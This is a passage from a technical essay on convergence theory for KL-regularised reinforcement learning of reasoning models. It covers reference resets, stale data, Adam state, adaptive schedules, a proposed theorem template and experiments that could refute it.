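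This saving has a limit. Just after a reset, the gradient of the KL penalty is zero, so an algorithm that resets after every gradient step is plain REINFORCE, with nothing to protect coverage. Huang and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 steps per round and found that 10 was the fastest, an optimum that no theorem yet predicts.

The nearest result is their strict KL tolerance for inexact rounds. They also give a version that is easier to measure in practice, which compares how much each response's log-probability rose relative to the average response with how much its reward exceeds the average reward. For a gap of 0.01 with η = 1 and a coverage of 20, the two must agree to within about 0.0001 (root mean square). If a response has 4,096 tokens and the errors all have the same sign, that allows an error of less than 3 × 10⁻⁸ per token, which is finer than the rounding of 32-bit floating-point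 numbers near 1.

R1-Zero's rounds ended far from their targets. Their nominal exposure totalled at least 26,000, while the log-odds of the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose by about 2.9. The comparison is rough because the AIME problems were test problems, but a theorem for such a run would have to start from the exposure each round actually delivers rather than its nominal exposure.

### Responses from an older policy

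The effect of stale data depends on what is stale. If both the responses and the reference come from the policy k rounds ago, an exact round produces a policy whose exposure is that older policy's exposure plus ηₜ. Training then splits into k + 1 interleaved sequences, each advancing once every k + 1 rounds. With η = 1 and a lag of eight rounds, 300 rounds give an exposure of about 33. The policy still converges, but it takes nine times as many rounds as it would without the lag.

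If only the responses are old and exact importance ratios correct for their age, the target does not change, but the gradient estimates are noisier. Clipping or omitting the ratios also biases the average gradient.

Language-model training computes the gradient at the current weights, but from responses that an older policy generated. Theories of asynchronous optimisation usually study a different delay, in which a gradient computed at old weights arrives late. For gradient descent on the loss θ²/2, a delay of eight steps lowers the upper limit on stable learning rates from 2 to 0.18.

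Two bounds on gradient bias come closer to a theorem covering changing schedules. The bound by Zhang and colleagues grows with the square of response length, and the bound by Döring and colleagues grows with the distance the weights have moved. Neither result shows how the bias accumulates in the policy over many rounds, or what happens when one response contains tokens from several policies.

### What the optimiser carries across a reset

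The exact solution involves no optimiser, so it leaves out the effect of optimiser state when the objective changes. Adam, the basis of AdamW, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and these averages still reflect the old objective after the change.

Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, calculate what happens to Adam's updates when a steady gradient suddenly becomes much larger. With the usual settings, the first update is √10, or about 3.2, times the intended size. By their formula, this ratio peaks at about 6.6 after a dozen steps and is still 3.2 after 100.

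A reference reset can cause such a jump. At the end of a well-solved round, the penalty's gradient cancels the reward's gradient. The reset removes the penalty's gradient, leaving only the reward's. The more accurately a run solves each round, as the theory recommends, the larger this jump is relative to the gradient just before it. In practice, sampling noise keeps the average squared gradient from falling to zero, which limits the effect.

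Experiments on games have given conflicting results about the remedy. Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, cleared Adam's averages whenever the learning target changed, and scores on Atari games improved. The similarity between the averaged gradient and the new one fell from 0.39 just before a change of target to zero just after it, so the old average did not help predict the new gradient's direction.

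Ellis and colleagues kept the averages and reset only Adam's step counter. With the value-based algorithm DQN, this method reached 65.7% of human-normalised performance on ten Atari games, compared with 28.8% for ordinary Adam and 23.5% for a full reset. With PPO on the game Craftax, a full reset before each new batch did far worse than ordinary Adam or resetting only the counter. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which may explain part of the conflict. Reset frequency also matters, since Asadi and colleagues found that clearing the averages at every step did not help. Training runs for reasoning models restart the optimiser much less often than once per batch, so neither result transfers directly.

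The closest theory is again from Sahu and colleagues. Their bound for Adam has separate terms for the initial error, the movement of the objective, the lag in the averaged gradient and the error in its scaling. In experiments on regression and matrix factorisation, plain gradient descent did better than Adam when the objective moved quickly, but worse when noise dominated.

The main tracking theorem establishes much less than these experiments do. Its bound includes a term for the averaged gradient that does not vanish even if the objective never changes. The theorem's assumptions imply that this term is at least β₁² times the squared diameter of the permitted region, up to an unstated constant. At the usual β₁ of 0.9, that is 0.81 times the squared diameter. The squared error can never exceed the squared diameter anyway, so the bound gives almost no information about how closely Adam tracks.

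*Analysis of Adam Algorithms for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) also gives tracking guarantees for Adam with changing parameters and data, but they apply to estimating a system and predicting its output. In policy optimisation, the learner also generates its own data. A theorem would still need to give a bound for Adam that holds in that setting and shrinks to zero when the objective stops changing.

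### Schedules that react to the run

Engineers often choose the next ηₜ after looking at the run. In the exact case, every run satisfies the bound with its own S, because the composition formula holds for any sequence of ηₜ, including a random one. S still has to keep growing, so a rule that halves ηₜ at every warning sign needs a lower limit on ηₜ.

With sampled data, a rule that sets η after seeing the current round's reward estimates can bias the policy. Suppose two responses are equally good, and each round's estimate of their reward difference is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. With η = 1, the log-odds between them drift randomly, with an average change of zero. If a rule halves η only in rounds where the estimate is negative, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.025 per round. After 100 rounds, the first response is typically about 12 times as likely as the second, although it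 is no better. If the rule chose η from earlier rounds only, the average change would still be zero.

Sahu and colleagues allow the distribution of the next sample and the position of the best weights to depend on everything observed so far, but not on the sample about to be drawn. Length-triggered learning-rate decay satisfies the corresponding condition if it uses only past lengths. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint after a collapse violates it, because the decision to discard updates depends on what happened after them.

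The tracking theorem also requires a constant learning rate. A theorem that covers changing schedules would need to allow a learning rate that depends on past data, and either exclude restarts or count the discarded branches as part of the run.

### A template

The pieces above suggest what a covering theorem could look like.

1. *Policy class.* The policy is any network that gives every response a positive probability. The theorem compares the final policy with some policy π° that the network can represent, instead of assuming that it can represent the optimum or every round's target. Let κ be KL(π°‖π_base). If π° is the base model without its wrong answers, κ is at most log C. Huang and colleagues already extend their tolerance theorem to comparison policies of this general kind.
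2. *Allowed schedules.* Before round t, engineers may choose the penalty, reward, prompts, length limit, learning rate, number of gradient steps and staleness from anything observed so far.
3. *Delivered exposure.* After round t, regress each response's change in log-probability on its reward. The slope hₜ is the exposure that the round delivered, and the sum of the hₜ must grow without limit.
4. *Residual error.* Let eₜ be the part of the change in log-probability that hₜrₜ does not explain. Then ωₜ is the average of eₜ over the final policy's responses minus its average over those of π°.
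5. *Change of objective.* Let dₜ be the largest difference between the reward in round t and the final reward.
6. *Quantity that converges.* The theorem bounds the gap in J_T, the expected reward under the final reward and prompt mix:

J_T(π°) − J_T(π_T) ≤ [κ + Σₜ(ωₜ + 2hₜdₜ)] / Σₜhₜ.

The inequality follows from the same comparison as in the exact case. It holds for every run and any choice of hₜ because the residuals include any shortfall in a round, so no experiment could refute it. A substantive theorem would have to give a bound on ωₜ and a lower bound on hₜ, both calculated in advance from the settings. Those two bounds would account for effects missing from the exact formula, such as clipping, optimiser memory or the moving exponent of Chen and colleagues.

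Longer responses require greater accuracy per token. If hₜ is 1 and the residuals may add at most 0.005 to the final gap, ωₜ must average no more than 0.005. This allows a systematic error of about 0.000001 per token for responses of 4,096 tokens, and a quarter of that for responses of 16,384 tokens. If the bound on ωₜ grew with the square of the length, the same increase in length would reduce the allowed error by a factor of 16. The theorem should therefore give a bound that grows linearly with length and depends on average errors rather than on the largest divergence in any context.

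The term for changing objectives is valid but loose. In the earlier example with two opposed reward models, exact calculation shows that the gap falls to 0.01 after about 305 rounds with the new reward, but the inequality guarantees this only after about 60,000. A better theorem would count only changes that alter which responses are best.

Engineers could estimate both halves of ωₜ during a run. For the first half, they could use the current policy's responses in place of the final policy's. For the second, they could sample from the base model before training and store the correct responses, which are samples from π° if π° is the base model with its wrong answers removed. At a success rate of 5%, 100 samples contain no correct response only 0.6% of the time. Engineers would then only need to compute the log-probabilities of the stored responses under each new policy. If the average log-probability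 falls while reward rises, coverage may be collapsing.

### A precedent from supervised training

The assumptions of such a theorem will not hold exactly for a transformer, but it could still be useful. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, give an example from pretraining. They use a bound for stochastic gradient descent on convex losses that accepts any learning-rate schedule. Its first two terms are

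D²/(2Σαₜ) + G²Σαₜ²/(2Σαₜ),

where D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones and G limits the size of the gradients. A third term makes the bound apply to the last weights, not to an average over the run. The first term plays the same role as log C/S.

The bound has the same shape as the loss curves of models with 124 and 210 million parameters, even though language models have non-convex losses and the experiments used AdamW. Unlike a more common bound on the best weights found so far, it reproduces the sudden drop in loss when the learning rate starts to fall near the end of training.

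The bound also helped in choosing learning rates. When Schaipp and colleagues extended a run from 50,000 steps to 100,000 or 200,000, they used the theory to cut the learning rate to 0.525 or 0.375 of its earlier value. This lowered the loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate unchanged, a gain that would otherwise have taken 6% or 7% more training. In another test, they started from the best learning rate for a schedule that decays only over the last 20% of training. Under the theory, a schedule that decays throughout needs twice that rate, and a sweep of learning rates confirmed this almost exactly. They say they cannot explain why the convex theory matches the experiments.

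*Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) uses the bound for forecasting, fitting D and G to data instead of interpreting them as distances and gradients. When fitted to the first half of a run, the formula predicted the second half with an R² of at least 0.95. This held for image models and GPT-2, and for optimisers including AdamW and Muon. Related formulas extrapolated to runs up to 80 times as long and models up to 70 times as large.

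Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the supervised bound depends on convexity. Even in the linear softmax model, the simplest case, the pretraining loss is convex but expected reward is not concave. Developers also train on the same prompts repeatedly, whereas Schaipp and colleagues rely on training and test loss being nearly equal, as they are when a model is trained on each text only once. The precedent is a reason to look for a formula with few constants that applies to any schedule and describes the last policy, but not to expect the convex formula itself to carry over.

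### Tests that could refute it

A good fit to one smooth curve would be weak evidence, as with ScaleRL's fitted ceilings. A stronger test would be to fit the constants on one schedule and use them to predict the result of another. The problems in Qi and colleagues' stability tests would suit this because their maximum reward is known.

The simplest test changes only the order of the penalties. It runs four rounds with η = 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 on prompts with a 5% success rate, then repeats them from the same starting point in reverse order. If the rounds are nearly exact, both runs should end at a success rate of 0.69. With a fixed reference, the exact solutions are 0.28 for rising η and 0.06 for falling η. With 1,000 responses to a prompt, the standard error of a success rate near 0.69 is about 0.015, so sampling noise could not hide differences this large. If the two runs ended at different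 success rates even though every round had converged, the composition formula would fail for that network.

Another test is whether exposure alone predicts each prompt's progress across schedules. Engineers would run several schedules with different penalties, numbers of gradient steps and reset intervals, and plot each prompt's log-odds of success against the exposure predicted from the settings. The curves for each prompt should coincide. Exposure has to be predicted before the runs, because measuring it from the same responses would make the agreement nearly automatic. Measurements at middling success rates are the most useful because they are more precise. With 1,000 responses, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.06 at a success rate of 0.5 but 0.32 at 0.99.

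Repeating a run with and without reference resets could separate the effect of the reference from that of the optimiser, if each version were run with AdamW's averages kept, with only its step counter reset, and with all its state cleared. If reference resets helped only when the optimiser also restarted, the coverage explanation would lose most of its support. Reference resets should help most on prompts with graded rewards, because coverage cannot collapse on a single prompt when rewards are 0 or 1.

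One could test changing rewards by training on one reward and then another, in both orders, and comparing the results with training on their sum. With equal exposure to each reward, the exact formula predicts the same final policy in all three cases. Large differences would show that the residuals depend on the training path and that the theorem has to model them.

Testing the length term requires changing only the length. Engineers could add a fixed number of irrelevant tokens to the reasoning the policy must write, keep the problems and rewards the same, and measure how the residual error grows. Quadratic growth would rule out the linear bound in the template. Each condition would also need several random seeds.
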